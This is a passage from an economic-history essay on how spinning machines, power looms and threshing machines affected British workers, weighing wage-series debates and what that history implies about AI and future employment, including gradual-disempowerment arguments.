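Yarn was only part of the cost of cloth, which made things worse for spinners and better for weavers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a piece of cloth costs 10s., half for yarn and half for weaving, and that the elasticity of demand for cloth is 1.5. Machines then raise each spinner's output tenfold and cut the cost of the yarn from 5s. to 6d. The cloth now costs 5s. 6d., and people buy about 2.45 times as much of it. Each weaver's output is unchanged, so the trade needs 2.45 times as many weavers. Despite the large rise in sales, it needs only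 about a quarter as many spinners, because each one now makes ten times as much yarn.

Schneider's figures allow a rough check. If output per worker in spinning rose a hundredfold and jobs fell from 700,000 to about 200,000, the formula gives an elasticity of demand for yarn of about 0.7. Demand probably responded less to price than this, since a growing population and new export markets would have raised sales anyway. The comparison is also inexact because the hand spinners worked part-time.

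### Handloom weavers

For about thirty years, weavers prospered from the machines that ruined the spinners. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, reports that the number of handloom weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Their weekly pay rose from 75d. (6s. 3d.) in 1770 to a peak of 276d. (23s.) in 1805. According to Allen, weavers earned two or three times as much as a labourer at the height of the boom.

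Allen argues that hand weavers' high pay encouraged inventors to replace them. Edmund Cartwright spent about £30,000 on power looms from the 1780s without producing a profitable one. In 1803 William Horrocks of Stockport patented a usable but slow design. It passed the shuttle across the cloth about 35 times a minute, averaged over the working day, while a good hand weaver managed 65. But a factory could run the loom for longer hours and pay women lower wages to mind it. Another invention of the same year prepared the yarn in advance, which let one woman and an assistant run two looms.

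Allen uses the accounts of a model mill to calculate what an investor would have earned from power looms at 1800–14 prices. A return of 15% required about 38 passes of the shuttle a minute, close to what Horrocks achieved. If hand weavers had been earning only a labourer's wage, cloth would have been cheaper, and the loom would have needed about 64 passes a minute to be worth installing. Manufacturers did not reach that speed until around 1820, after years of improving looms already in use. Allen therefore thinks that without the weavers' high pay, the power loom might not have been worth developing.

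Ulster's linen trade supports this argument. By the 1840s power looms needed only small changes to weave linen, but manufacturers there kept using hand weavers because they were cheap. They switched to power looms in the 1850s, after the famine had reduced the population and wages had risen. Allen's similar claim about spinning is less convincing. Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, reports research showing that spinners' pay did not rise during the eighteenth century, partly because the merchants who gave out the work could act together to hold it down. High demand for workers can give employers a reason to mechanise, but they also mechanised work that was already cheap.

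By 1830 weavers were back to 75d. a week. A weaver was paid what was left of the cloth's price after the merchant had covered yarn and other costs, so a small fall in the price could cut the weaver's pay heavily. On Allen's figures for 1800–14, a piece of standard cloth sold for 279d., the yarn for it cost 189d., and a good weaver made about two pieces a week. If the price had fallen by 11%, to 249d., with yarn and other costs unchanged, the weaver would have lost about 63d. a week, which was all that he earned above a labourer's wage.

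The power loom caused only part of the fall in hand weavers' pay. Their pay began to drop after the wars with France ended in 1815, when few firms had power looms. High earnings had drawn nearly a quarter of a million people into the trade, so there were probably too many weavers once the boom was over. Better power looms spread in the 1820s and 1830s and ended any chance that pay would recover. By mid-century, a building labourer in Lancashire earned three to four times as much as a hand weaver.

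Handloom weavers' pay collapsed before their employment did. There were still about 240,000 of them in 1820, and the number did not fall to 43,000 until 1850. A weaver with his own loom could always take another piece at a lower rate, so he counted as employed while his family went hungry. Charles Hindley described this kind of distress around Bolton in 1835, a few miles from the Ashworths' mills.

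Mechanisation was easier on existing workers in bootmaking, which changed more slowly. Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) reproduces the summary of a study of English census records from 1851 to 1911. The trade lost 152,000 craft jobs and gained 144,000 new ones, but few bootmakers had to leave it. The old craft shrank mainly because young men stopped entering it. Census occupations don't show what people earned, however. A similar count would have missed much of the handloom weavers' ruin, since many of them kept their occupation but lost most of their income.

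### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Threshing machines took winter work away from farm labourers. Before the machines arrived, men spent months beating grain with flails to separate it from the straw. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, cite an estimate that threshing brought in up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. A landowner near Canterbury said that in his parish, which had no machines, at least fifteen men could find threshing work until May.

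Andrew Meikle invented a working threshing machine in 1786, and farmers adopted it more quickly after 1810, when it became cheaper and more reliable. A horse-powered machine raised output per worker about fivefold, and a water-powered one tenfold. Lower threshing costs did little to increase the amount of grain to thresh, so demand for threshing was inelastic. The machines created no skilled jobs, because women and boys could work them. As with other winter layoffs, a farmer who replaced men with a machine saved their wages, while other ratepayers helped to pay for their relief.

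In August 1830, labourers in Kent began breaking threshing machines. Over the next two years there were more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, including arson and attacks on officials. The unrest became known as the Swing riots, after the "Captain Swing" who signed many of the threatening letters. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. The army put down the revolt, and courts passed 252 death sentences, of which the authorities carried out 19.

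Bad harvests, low wages and anger at poor relief contributed to the riots, so Caprettini and Voth tried to isolate the effect of the machines. They searched sixty regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, added the machines listed in county farming surveys, and compared their locations with records of the riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one.

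Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the machines' effect on riots. The two economists therefore used soil type as an instrument for the number of machines. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers usually grew on lighter soils, and parishes with lighter soils did have more machines. These parishes also had more riots in 1830–32, although they had not been more violent before. Using this instrument, the economists estimate that each extra machine led to about 6.4 more riots, compared with roughly 0.4 in the direct comparison.

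The larger figure, 6.4 riots for each machine, cannot be right as it stands. Caprettini and Voth found about 600 machines, which would imply more than 3,800 riots, more than took place. Their sources missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of these parishes had appeared in an advertisement, so each recorded machine probably stands for several others. Wheat-growing parishes may also have been more prone to riot because they offered so little work in winter, with or without machines. The evidence that machines caused riots is still fairly strong, but it is much less clear how many they caused.

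Machines seem to have had a modest effect on unemployment. Caprettini and Voth give winter unemployment as 7.6% where machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere. These figures are probably the increase from summer to winter, since the averages they give for all parishes with data are 12.8% in winter and 6.7% in summer. The difference of about two percentage points would not include men who still had some work but earned less.

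In the half of parishes closer to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong as in the other half. Caprettini and Voth suggest that labourers there could leave for other work instead of rioting. This fits the higher farm wages around the northern mills. However, the finding comes from a simple comparison, and parishes near towns differed in other ways. The link was also stronger where there was more enclosure. But enclosure can hardly have been the main cause of the riots, because they were concentrated in southern counties with relatively little enclosure, while the heavily enclosed Midlands stayed mostly quiet.

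### Engels' pause

Spinners, weavers and threshers were large groups, but their losses do not show what happened to workers as a whole, since mines, building sites and mills were hiring at the same time. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. He named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in the 1840s that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage-earners.

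Allen argues that a shortage of capital, rather than surplus labour from the villages, held wages down. Farming employed only 36% of the workforce in 1801, which he thinks was too small a share to have had that effect, and the poor laws encouraged men to stay in the countryside. The new methods could raise output only with investment in mills, machines, houses and roads, and employers could not easily substitute labour for these. In his model, a 10% change in the cost of labour relative to capital would change capital per worker by only about 2%. Owners of capital could therefore keep most of the gains. Workers saved almost nothing, so investment depended on profits and rents. Profits rose from about a fifth of national income to over two fifths, and owners reinvested part of them. By the middle of the century there was enough capital for the new technology, and wages began to rise with output.

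Allen then ran the model with one cause removed at a time. With no acceleration in productivity, output per worker did not grow and inequality did not rise. With the new technology but no population growth, wages almost kept up with output, because the country did not have to equip and house so many extra workers. The pause in the model therefore required both machines and population growth. The model reproduces the main trends without the French wars, bad harvests or the Corn Laws (taxes on imported grain), which Allen takes as a sign that these were incidental. But this does not prove that the wars had no effect. The model also treats all labour as alike, so it cannot represent a spinner in Norfolk who cannot take a job in Derbyshire.

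### The rival wage series

Historians disagree about both figures in Allen's comparison. Crafts used Allen's method to recalculate the growth of output per worker and got 39% rather than 46%. Estimates of real wages differ much more.

| Measure | Change from 1780 to 1840 |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen's figure | 46% |
| Output per worker, Crafts's correction | 39% |
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
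| Real wages, Feinstein's earnings with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |

Charles Feinstein's index is the most widely accepted. Gregory Clark built a new index of prices, and on his figures wages grew faster than output. Allen replies that some parts of Clark's index are better than Feinstein's and others worse, and that combining the best of each gives a result much closer to Feinstein's. He adds that even Clark's series shows a pause in wage growth, though a milder one. When Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf account for changes in the length of the working year, most of the pause disappears. If people earned more in a year partly by working more days, they also had less free time.

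Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the more optimistic series. Using Allen's measure of what wages would buy, he finds that wages rose by 27% between 1770 and 1840 while output per worker rose by 44%. Wages still lagged, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 12% and 46%.

He also points out that wages can lag behind output in this sense without employers keeping a larger share. Employers compare wages with the price of what they sell, while workers compare them with the price of what they buy. Cotton cloth became much cheaper, but much of it was exported, and British workers spent most of their money on food and rent. Relative to the prices of everything the country produced, wages rose by 40% between 1770 and 1840, nearly as much as output per worker. By this measure, labour's share of national income hardly changed, from 61% in 1770 to 59% in 1840, while the share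 going to profits grew from 17% to 28%, mostly at the expense of landlords. Allen's 2009 estimates, however, put labour's share at about 56% in 1770 and 49% in the 1840s.

Even a small rise in wages looks impressive given how fast the population grew. Crafts and Mills (2023), in *Considering the counterfactual*, estimate that before 1760 the English economy could support population growth of only 0.4% a year without real wages falling, and that this limit then rose to 1.5%. Between 1770 and 1820 the population grew by about 1.1% a year. According to Crafts, this growth would have reduced real wages by around a quarter under the old relationship, but they rose by about 12%. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, therefore suggests that slow wage growth may have been a good outcome. The rise in wages is also some of the best evidence that demand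 for labour was growing strongly across the economy, because employers took on many more workers without lowering average pay.

But average wages leave out people who lost their work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a labourer earns 8s. a week and his wife earns 2s. by spinning. If his real wage rises by 12% and her spinning disappears, a wage index for men shows the gain, but the family's real income falls from 10s. to just under 9s. Schneider argues in a working paper that historians need to include unemployment when they study living standards in this period. Nobody has yet produced a national series that does so, but one would probably look worse than the optimistic wage series, especially for the rural south.

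### ITIF's objection

In December 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objected to the use of Engels' pause as a warning about AI. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* responded to a newspaper column by James Pethokoukis, who feared that a similar delay in sharing the gains from AI would turn people against it. ITIF called the usual account of the pause "at best contested and, at worst, simply wrong".

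It cites one journal article which found that workers' material gains after 1820 were even larger than optimists had claimed, and another which found that labour's share of income changed little between 1820 and 1870. It adds that Britain was paying off heavy war debts, that repeated bad harvests lowered living standards, and that labour productivity grew by less than 0.4% a year between 1770 and 1830, so there was little new output for anyone to take.

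The two articles cannot settle what happened before 1820, forty years into the period Allen describes. In a 2020 note, ITIF conceded, citing Crafts, that wages grew by 12% between 1770 and 1820 while output per worker grew by 16%. War debts and bad harvests are a better objection to blaming machines for low wages. Taxes to pay interest on the debt could have moved income from workers to bondholders, and higher bread prices would have reduced what wages bought. But bad harvests also reduced output, so they explain low wages better than they explain a gap between wages and output.

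Slow productivity growth is ITIF's strongest argument. If output per worker rose by only 16% in fifty years, wages could not have risen much more than that for long, however the country shared its income. Crafts agrees that the period is a poor example of rapid technical progress at workers' expense, but he calls mechanisation's effect on some workers, such as handloom weavers and threshers, "devastating". Textiles, metals and machine-making still accounted for only 13.4% of employment in 1851, so machines could transform those trades while barely raising national output per worker. Between 1770 and 1830, spinning machines raised output per worker in their trade around a hundredfold and left most hand spinners without work, while output per worker across the economy grew by about a quarter.

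## What historians and economists infer about future unemployment

Spinning machines left most hand spinners without work, yet two centuries later most British adults still earn a living from a job. Economists disagree about what this implies for AI. In 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* asked 16 of them for forecasts. Chandar, a member of the panel, reported in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* that all 16 expected AI to raise productivity, but five expected a net loss of jobs, eight no change and two a net gain.

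### New trades and extra spending

In a chapter added to *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821, the economist David Ricardo explained the hopeful argument that workers displaced by machines will find other work. He had believed this for most of his career. If a machine lets stocking makers produce four times as many stockings, and customers buy only twice as many, the trade needs half as many workers. But the capital that paid the other half still exists, and its owners want a profit on it, so they hire people to make something else. They can find buyers because, as Adam Smith had observed, people can eat only so much but never stop wanting better clothes, houses and furniture.

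The record since then fits this reasoning. Schneider and Vipond (2023) write in *The Past and Future of Work* that new jobs have outnumbered lost ones over the last two hundred years, although some workers became unemployed or saw their skills lose value. An IMF article (2025) also argues that if successive waves of technology had kept raising unemployment, only a small and shrinking share of people would still be working.

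Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong* (2026) quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, who points out that the United States gains about 5 million jobs a month and loses 4.8 million, and expects AI to be one more change of this kind. On these figures, employers can absorb a great many people who lose their jobs, but a 4% fall in job creation would wipe out the net gain. According to the article's headline, Tabarrok thinks 40% unemployment and a three-day week are the same thing. Both cut the hours of a five-day week by 40%, but unemployment leaves two people in five with no wage instead of sharing the lost hours among everyone.

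MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming* quotes David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, speaking to a *Wall Street Journal* panel in June 2026: "Technology automates, it complements and it creates new expertise and new work." Autor also doubted that human judgment, moral reasoning, empathy and know-how would lose all economic value. His remark about new expertise describes the past fairly well, but evidence about cotton mills cannot confirm his expectation about judgment and empathy, which is a forecast of what AI will be unable to do or what customers will not want it to do.

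In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a November commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, Rikki Schlott (2026) calls history "a helpful guide for what can often feel like unprecedented times". The headline includes the claim that technology makes lives better, not worse. That is a safe claim about most people born in Britain since 1850, but many hand spinners died before it became true.

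The two hundred years also contain fewer tests of large-scale displacement than they seem to. Schneider and Vipond think machines may have displaced workers between 1750 and 1850 on a scale not seen since, and that early digital technology mostly assisted workers instead of replacing them. If AI replaces people on a large scale, the easier transitions of the twentieth century are a poor guide. The closest precedent would be the first Industrial Revolution, when many displaced workers never recovered what they had lost.

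### Ricardo's machine

In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, the economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) write that Ricardo told MPs in 1819 that machines did not reduce employers' need for workers. By 1821 he had changed his mind and used an example to explain why.

A capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays a year's wages. His workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000. He sets aside £13,000 of this for next year's wages and keeps £2,000, a 10% profit on his £20,000.

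One year the employer has half the workers build a machine while the rest keep producing necessities. The machine and the necessities are each worth £7,500. He takes his usual £2,000 out of the necessities, which leaves £5,500 for wages. His buildings, machine and remaining goods are still worth £20,000 in total, but he can now pay for less than half as much labour as before.

| | Before the machine | While workers build it | Afterwards |
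|---|---|---|---|
| Wages for the year | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Owner's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

At 10s. a week, £13,000 employs 500 people for a year and £5,500 employs about 211.

Ricardo had previously assumed that whatever raised profits and rents would also raise total output, which supports the workers. The example shows that profit can rise while output falls. Owners choose machines for their effect on profit, so if this machine brought in £2,100 a year instead of £2,000, the owner would install it even though it halved what his business produced. Ricardo concluded that workers were right, as a matter of economics, to think machinery often harmed them. Paul Krugman calls this "capital-biased technological change", which raises the demand for capital and reduces the demand for labour.

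Ricardo still opposed holding machinery back. His example supposed a sudden invention that used up money already set aside for wages, but real inventions spread gradually and owners paid for them mostly out of new savings. Cheaper goods would also help owners save more and, in time, hire more people. If Britain discouraged machines, its capital would go abroad and employ nobody at home.

Nassau Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), thought machinery could lower wages generally in only two cases. In the first, which was Ricardo's, people build machines when they would otherwise have produced things that workers consume. In the second, the machine itself consumes more of those things than it produces. Ricardo's chapter gives a similar example, in which a farmer who employs a hundred men finds it more profitable to give the food of fifty of them to horses.

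In *A Farewell to Alms*, the economic historian Gregory Clark (2006) objects instead that the unemployment in Ricardo's example depends on a wage fixed at subsistence. If pay can fall, and employers can use more labour alongside each machine, everyone can find some work. Clark admits that this is little comfort without knowing what the work will pay. Shared among all 500 people, Ricardo's £5,500 comes to about 4s. 3d. a week each. The handloom weavers similarly kept their trade for decades but lost most of their income from it.

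### New tasks and the power to bargain

Acemoglu and Johnson think that the weavers probably changed Ricardo's mind. He had rejected a similar argument in 1817 from John Barton, who wrote about the condition of labourers. In 1819 Ricardo joined a parliamentary committee on the poor laws, while weavers were protesting about their pay. That August, in the Peterloo Massacre, the authorities in Manchester used force against a crowd of perhaps 60,000 people demanding political reform. Acemoglu and Johnson's explanation is plausible, though they concede that nobody has found the moment when he changed his view.

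Historians and economists use the weavers' history to work out when machines help workers. An employer deciding whether to hire considers how much one more worker would add, which can fall even as average output per worker rises. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten people weave 100 pieces of cloth a week, and new looms then let two people weave the same amount. Average output per worker rises from 10 pieces to 50, but if two people are enough to run the looms, a third would add almost nothing.

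Demand for labour can recover if a related trade expands, as weaving did when machines made yarn cheap. Acemoglu and Johnson put more emphasis on new tasks. Railways created new kinds of work from the 1830s, and after about 1850 manufacturers hired many more people for design, repair, maintenance and clerical work. Even then, workers may need political or bargaining power to get a share of the gains. Before 1832 fewer than a tenth of British men could vote, workers had no legal right to bargain collectively, and factory owners informally agreed not to hire people who had quit another mill nearby.

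Acemoglu and Johnson therefore expect AI to help workers if firms use it to give people new tasks, for example by supplying better information for decisions, and if workers can bargain over the proceeds. If firms use it mainly to replace and monitor their staff, the results could be as bad as in the early nineteenth century, or worse. They insist that the outcome is a choice, because incentives and politics influence what inventors work on.

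The distinction between replacing a worker and creating a task is useful, but the English evidence supports it less clearly than they suggest. They quote the Hammonds' view that an expanding trade soon absorbed the workers displaced from spinning. That can be true only of the cotton districts. Handloom weaving gained about 200,000 jobs between 1780 and 1820, but hand spinning had employed some 700,000 people, and in many villages nothing replaced it.

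The power loom also cannot explain most of the fall in weavers' pay before 1820. On Acemoglu and Johnson's figures, weekly pay fell from 240d. in 1806 to 99d. in 1820, when Britain had 14,150 power looms and 240,000 hand weavers. Even if each power loom did the work of three hand looms, power looms would have matched the output of less than a fifth of the hand weavers. Overcrowding in the trade and the end of the wartime boom probably did more to lower pay.

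The effect of bargaining power on wages is harder to isolate. Real wages were rising with output by the middle of the nineteenth century, before the Reform Act of 1867 gave many working men in towns the vote and before Parliament fully legalised unions in 1871. Allen's explanation, that Britain had by then built up enough capital to use the new technology widely, fits the timing better. The best evidence that bargaining power affected wages comes from after 1875, when employers could no longer have workers arrested for leaving and wages in the coal counties began to follow the price of coal.

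### Labour as the scarce ingredient

Acemoglu and Johnson's remedy requires tasks that people can do better or more cheaply than machines. They quote a private letter of 1821 in which Ricardo wrote that if machinery could do all the work that people then did, "there would be no demand for labor".

In his lecture *The economics of transformative AI*, the University of Virginia economist Anton Korinek argues that AI could end the scarcity of labour that the Industrial Revolution created. Before industry, he says, land was the scarce ingredient in production. There were so many people that an extra worker produced little more than he ate, and the lords who controlled land held the power. The Industrial Revolution made it possible to multiply machines much faster than people. Every machine needed workers, so labour became scarce, and its scarcity eventually raised living standards in rich countries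 about twentyfold. With AI, a firm that wants more labour could start up another server farm or build another robot.

Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and an AI system can do the same work for $3. No employer will keep paying $30. The clerk can accept $3 or compete with many other clerks for work that AI does less cheaply. Korinek expects most of the adjustment to come through wages, as people who need an income accept lower pay. Employment could therefore stay high while workers grew poorer, as it did among handloom weavers in the 1820s.

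He does not expect a steady decline, because better technology and more machines make workers more valuable even as automation makes them less so, and the gains may be larger for a long time. In one of his simulations, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then collapse. The 80% figure depends on his inputs, but if wages followed this pattern, their early rise would be poor evidence of what came later. He also notes that only 10 to 20% of the economy is purely mental work, so AI without capable robots would still leave people something to do in most jobs.

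Carnegie Endowment (2026) quotes Korinek as saying that if the effort to build human-level AI succeeds, "we are not looking at another Industrial Revolution", and that labour may become optional for the economy. In his lecture he contrasts this with Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add only 0.07% a year to growth. The two economists agree that workers could lose from AI but disagree greatly about how much it will be able to do.

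Korinek moves too quickly through the period when the mills were new. Labour became generally scarce in Britain only later, once investment had outrun population growth. In 1834 Robert Hyde Greg was short of workers in Cheshire, but more than half the men of Pulborough had recently gone through a winter without work. The population was growing fast, and wages lagged behind output for decades during Engels' pause. This correction leaves Korinek's argument about the future mostly intact. It also gives an example of what he fears, because pay stayed low where employers could easily find more workers.

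### The working horse

Clark compares human workers with horses. England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901, more than ever before, although steam had long since replaced them in long-distance haulage and in driving machinery. By 1924 there were fewer than two million. Farmers and hauliers could have kept every horse at work if its upkeep had been cheap enough, but after the petrol engine arrived, many horses no longer earned enough to cover their feed.

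*Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on LessWrong, shows that the history of horses' work would have looked encouraging in 1900. A horse could pull about fifty times as much along a canal as on a road, but cheap transport increased traffic so much that Britain did not need fewer horses. The railway between Liverpool and Manchester cut the daily coaches on that route from twenty-nine in early 1830 to one by 1833. Yet passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Machines had replaced horses at some tasks and created other work for them, just as optimists say machines do for people. But tractors and lorries could eventually do nearly all of a horse's work, and by 1960 the American horse population had fallen 85% from its peak.

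Some economists reply that comparative advantage will protect people. Even if machines are better at everything, their lead will be larger in some tasks than in others, so it will be efficient to leave people the work where that lead is smallest. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and his co-authors used this principle in 2015 to predict that most workers would still have useful tasks. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run* finds that in the simplest models wages rise once machines can do everything people can, because people gain by trading with them, though it accepts that wages could also fall to zero.

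The LessWrong essay uses a horse and a tractor to show the limit of the protection that comparative advantage gives. In a day the horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (one ton carried one mile, five times over), and the tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. If it ploughs one of the farmer's acres, the tractor saves a fifth of a day and can haul another 10 ton-miles. If that extra haulage earns 3s. and the horse costs 2s. a day to keep, the farmer keeps the horse. If competition from other tractors then cuts the earnings to 1s. 6d., he sells it, although its comparative advantage has not changed. Falling feed prices help the horse only if they fall fast enough. In the United States the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, and horses still disappeared.

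The comparison between workers and horses has a poor forecasting record. The economist Wassily Leontief used it in 1966 to warn that machines might replace workers as they had replaced horses. He seemed to be right when American unemployment passed 10% in 1982, but the rate then fell and stayed well below that level for most of the next forty years.

Clark gives two reasons why people did better than horses: they can recognise and handle all sorts of objects, and they understand other people, which makes them useful in selling. His examples include fast-food cooks, cleaners and call-centre staff. Now that software can hold a conversation, call-centre work is a much weaker example than cleaning hotel rooms. Both reasons depend on what machines could not yet do, and Clark warned that nothing in the past guarantees that unskilled workers will keep benefiting so much from growth.

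People also differ from horses in ways unrelated to skill. They can own shares in the companies that make machines, vote for pensions and break the machines. If machines made human labour worthless, people could still live well on income from property or the state, so the fate of horses replaced by tractors is a better guide to wages than to living standards.

### Machines that need no hands

The history of the mills suggests another argument for pessimism about future employment. Employers and the state pressed people into the mills because the machines could not run without workers. Future machines may not need workers, so this history is no assurance that there will be jobs.

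Employers and the state pressed only some of the workers into the mills. Parish officers bound children to mill owners, and some poor law officials stopped a widow's allowance when she refused to go north. But many workers came for the pay or grew up in the towns, and poor relief also kept southern labourers at home. The argument does not require compulsion, though, as long as mill owners went to real trouble to find workers. They plainly did: they built cottages, housed apprentices and paid fathers for farm work to get their children into the mill.

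The next claim, that they did this because the machines needed workers, is also mostly right. Greg's machinery stood idle for lack of workers, and employers later prosecuted more people for leaving their jobs when trade was good. Some employers wanted cheap labour more than additional labour, which makes it harder to say how many people they would have hired at the going wage, but a spinning mule or power loom still soon stopped producing if nobody tended it.

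A mill that ran without workers would remove relatively few jobs, because tending the new machines was never the main source of work. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together provided only about 13% of jobs. Far more people farmed, built houses, dug coal, sewed or cleaned. If a town has 100 workers and the mill that employs ten of them becomes fully automatic, those ten lose their jobs and the other 90 keep theirs. Cheaper cloth also leaves customers with more to spend on what the 90 produce. The town runs short of work only if future machines can also do most of what the 90 do, for less than a person can live on.

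The argument therefore works only if machines can replace people almost everywhere, including in whatever new trades appear. If they can, the fact that people found other work in the past is no longer reassuring. People who lost work to the old machines, or at least their children, could find other jobs because there was so much that machines could not do. Anyone who expects the same to happen again needs a reason other than the experience of 1850 to think that enough such work will remain.

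But this does not prove that unemployment will follow. To predict mass unemployment, one would have to show that the new machines will be cheaper than people in nearly every job, that firms can build and power enough of them, and that customers and lawmakers will accept them. The history of cotton cannot show whether any of these conditions will hold.

Looking for signs that employers had stopped pursuing workers would not help either. The decline of parish apprenticeship showed that an employer may make no effort to recruit because enough people already come asking for work.

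### Whether rulers provide for people they do not need

People without jobs could still be comfortable if those with money and power provided them with an income. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, are pessimistic about this. They argue that economies and states have served people tolerably well partly because neither could function without them. People influence institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also simply by being necessary. If AI did the work, a state could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would have little reason to make sure its citizens were represented. Companies could use their growing wealth to obtain laws that favoured replacing more people with AI. People might lose control gradually, during an economic boom, without any AI system seizing power.

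Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), comparing AI to oil in countries where oil revenue funds the government, which can neglect its people because it does not depend on their work. Korinek points out that governments now raise most of their money from taxes on labour. He proposes replacing these with taxes on consumption and later on AI capital. The new taxes would pay for public services but would also leave the state less dependent on people's work.

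Parts of the English record support this view. Southern farmers relied on parish relief to keep labourers for the harvest, and mill towns such as Stockport used it to keep skilled workers for the next boom. Employers in both places had a selfish reason to want people supported when work was short.

Workers who were needed were not always treated well, however. Russian landowners needed peasants so badly in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries that the government took away the peasants' freedom to leave, and the early country mills needed parish apprentices, who had no say in where they went. Workers gain from being useful when they can refuse to work or go elsewhere. People who now have that freedom would therefore lose the most if they were no longer useful to employers.

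The Old Poor Law is stronger evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' argument. From the end of the sixteenth century, English parishes had a legal duty to support the old, the sick and orphaned children, few of whom were of much use to an employer and almost none of whom could vote. Relief did not shrink when labour became plentiful. Spending peaked in 1818–20, after the wars with France, when many villages had more men than work. Ratepayers complained but kept paying for decades. The ruling class controlled both Parliament and the parish meeting, yet it maintained a costly system for people it mostly did not need, whether out of duty, habit or fear of disorder.

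Fear of disorder gave poor people some influence even when nobody would hire them. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises scenarios such as *Gradual Disempowerment* for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. In 1830, farm labourers interrupted the spread of threshing machines by attacking more than 500 of them in six months. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that AI may give governments much more influence over what people think and do, which would make organised resistance harder. Even without that added influence, the English government used the army to put down the rioters, and the revolt helped to persuade Parliament that the old system of relief had failed.

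Poor relief shrank quickly with the New Poor Law of 1834, and real spending per head fell by more than two fifths in the decade after 1831. This fits the fear that people without economic or political power keep their income only as long as others are willing to pay it.

The harshest rules of the 1834 Poor Law Amendment Act applied to people who were able to work. The Act's supporters believed that jobs existed, or would exist once farmers had to pay a full wage, and they wanted to push people into them. Parliament therefore did not cut relief because it had stopped needing labourers, and a workhouse test makes little sense if there is no work. A government facing permanent mass unemployment could not keep relief low in order to push people into jobs, though it could still want to save money.

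The poor rate was a tax on property, so parishes could collect it even when there was little work. Property owners also decided how generous poor relief should be, because they dominated the parish meeting and farm labourers generally had no vote for the Parliament that passed the Act of 1834.

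## Whether employers will still need workers

People will have to rely on the goodwill of property owners only if employers stop wanting to pay them for work. Economists who study this question usually divide jobs into tasks, because a machine seldom takes over a whole job at once.

### Tasks, output and the wage bill

In a model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published in 2018, production consists of many tasks, and firms give each one to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurance office settles 100 claims a week. Each claim takes six hours of paperwork and four hours of talking to customers, so the staff work 1,000 hours. If AI takes over the paperwork, the same claims need only 400 hours. But the office can now charge less and win more business, which raises demand for the task people still do. At 250 claims a week, the staff are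 back to 1,000 hours. If AI also creates a new task, such as an hour spent checking each decision, the staff reach 1,000 hours at 200 claims.

How much business grows depends partly on how customers respond to a lower price, as it did with yarn, and partly on how much money the machine saves. Software that costs nearly as much as the clerks it replaces still takes away their six hours of work, but it hardly makes claims cheaper, so it brings in little new business. In this model, a machine that is only slightly cheaper than people can harm workers more than a much cheaper one.

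The same reasoning applies to a whole economy. The wage bill, the total employers pay in wages, equals output multiplied by labour's share of it. Automation reduces that share and raises output, so the wage bill can rise, fall or stay the same. In this invented example, output grows just enough to keep the wage bill at 60.

| Labour's share | Output | Wage bill | Income of machine owners |
|---|---|---|---|
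| 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 150 | 60 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 600 | 60 | 540 |

If labour's share of income falls from 60% to 40%, output has to grow by half to keep total wages the same. If the share falls to 10%, output has to reach six times its original level. The fall during the Industrial Revolution was much smaller. Robert Allen estimates that labour's share in Britain fell from about 56% to 49%, so a 14% rise in output was enough to make up for it.

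The number of jobs can fall even when the wage bill stays the same. A wage bill of 60 could pay 60 people 1 each or 20 specialists 3 each, and a shift from the first to the second would remove two thirds of the jobs. The number of jobs can also hold steady while the wage bill collapses, as happened for a time in handloom weaving.

### When machines can do every task

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by complexity and model what happens to wages as machines take over increasingly complex ones. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do every task people can do. In their model, wages depend on whether automation outpaces the investment that makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. If enough harder tasks always remain, wages may rise forever. If the tasks people can do have a maximum complexity and machines reach it,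 wages collapse. A shortage of a resource whose supply is fixed could make the fall worse.

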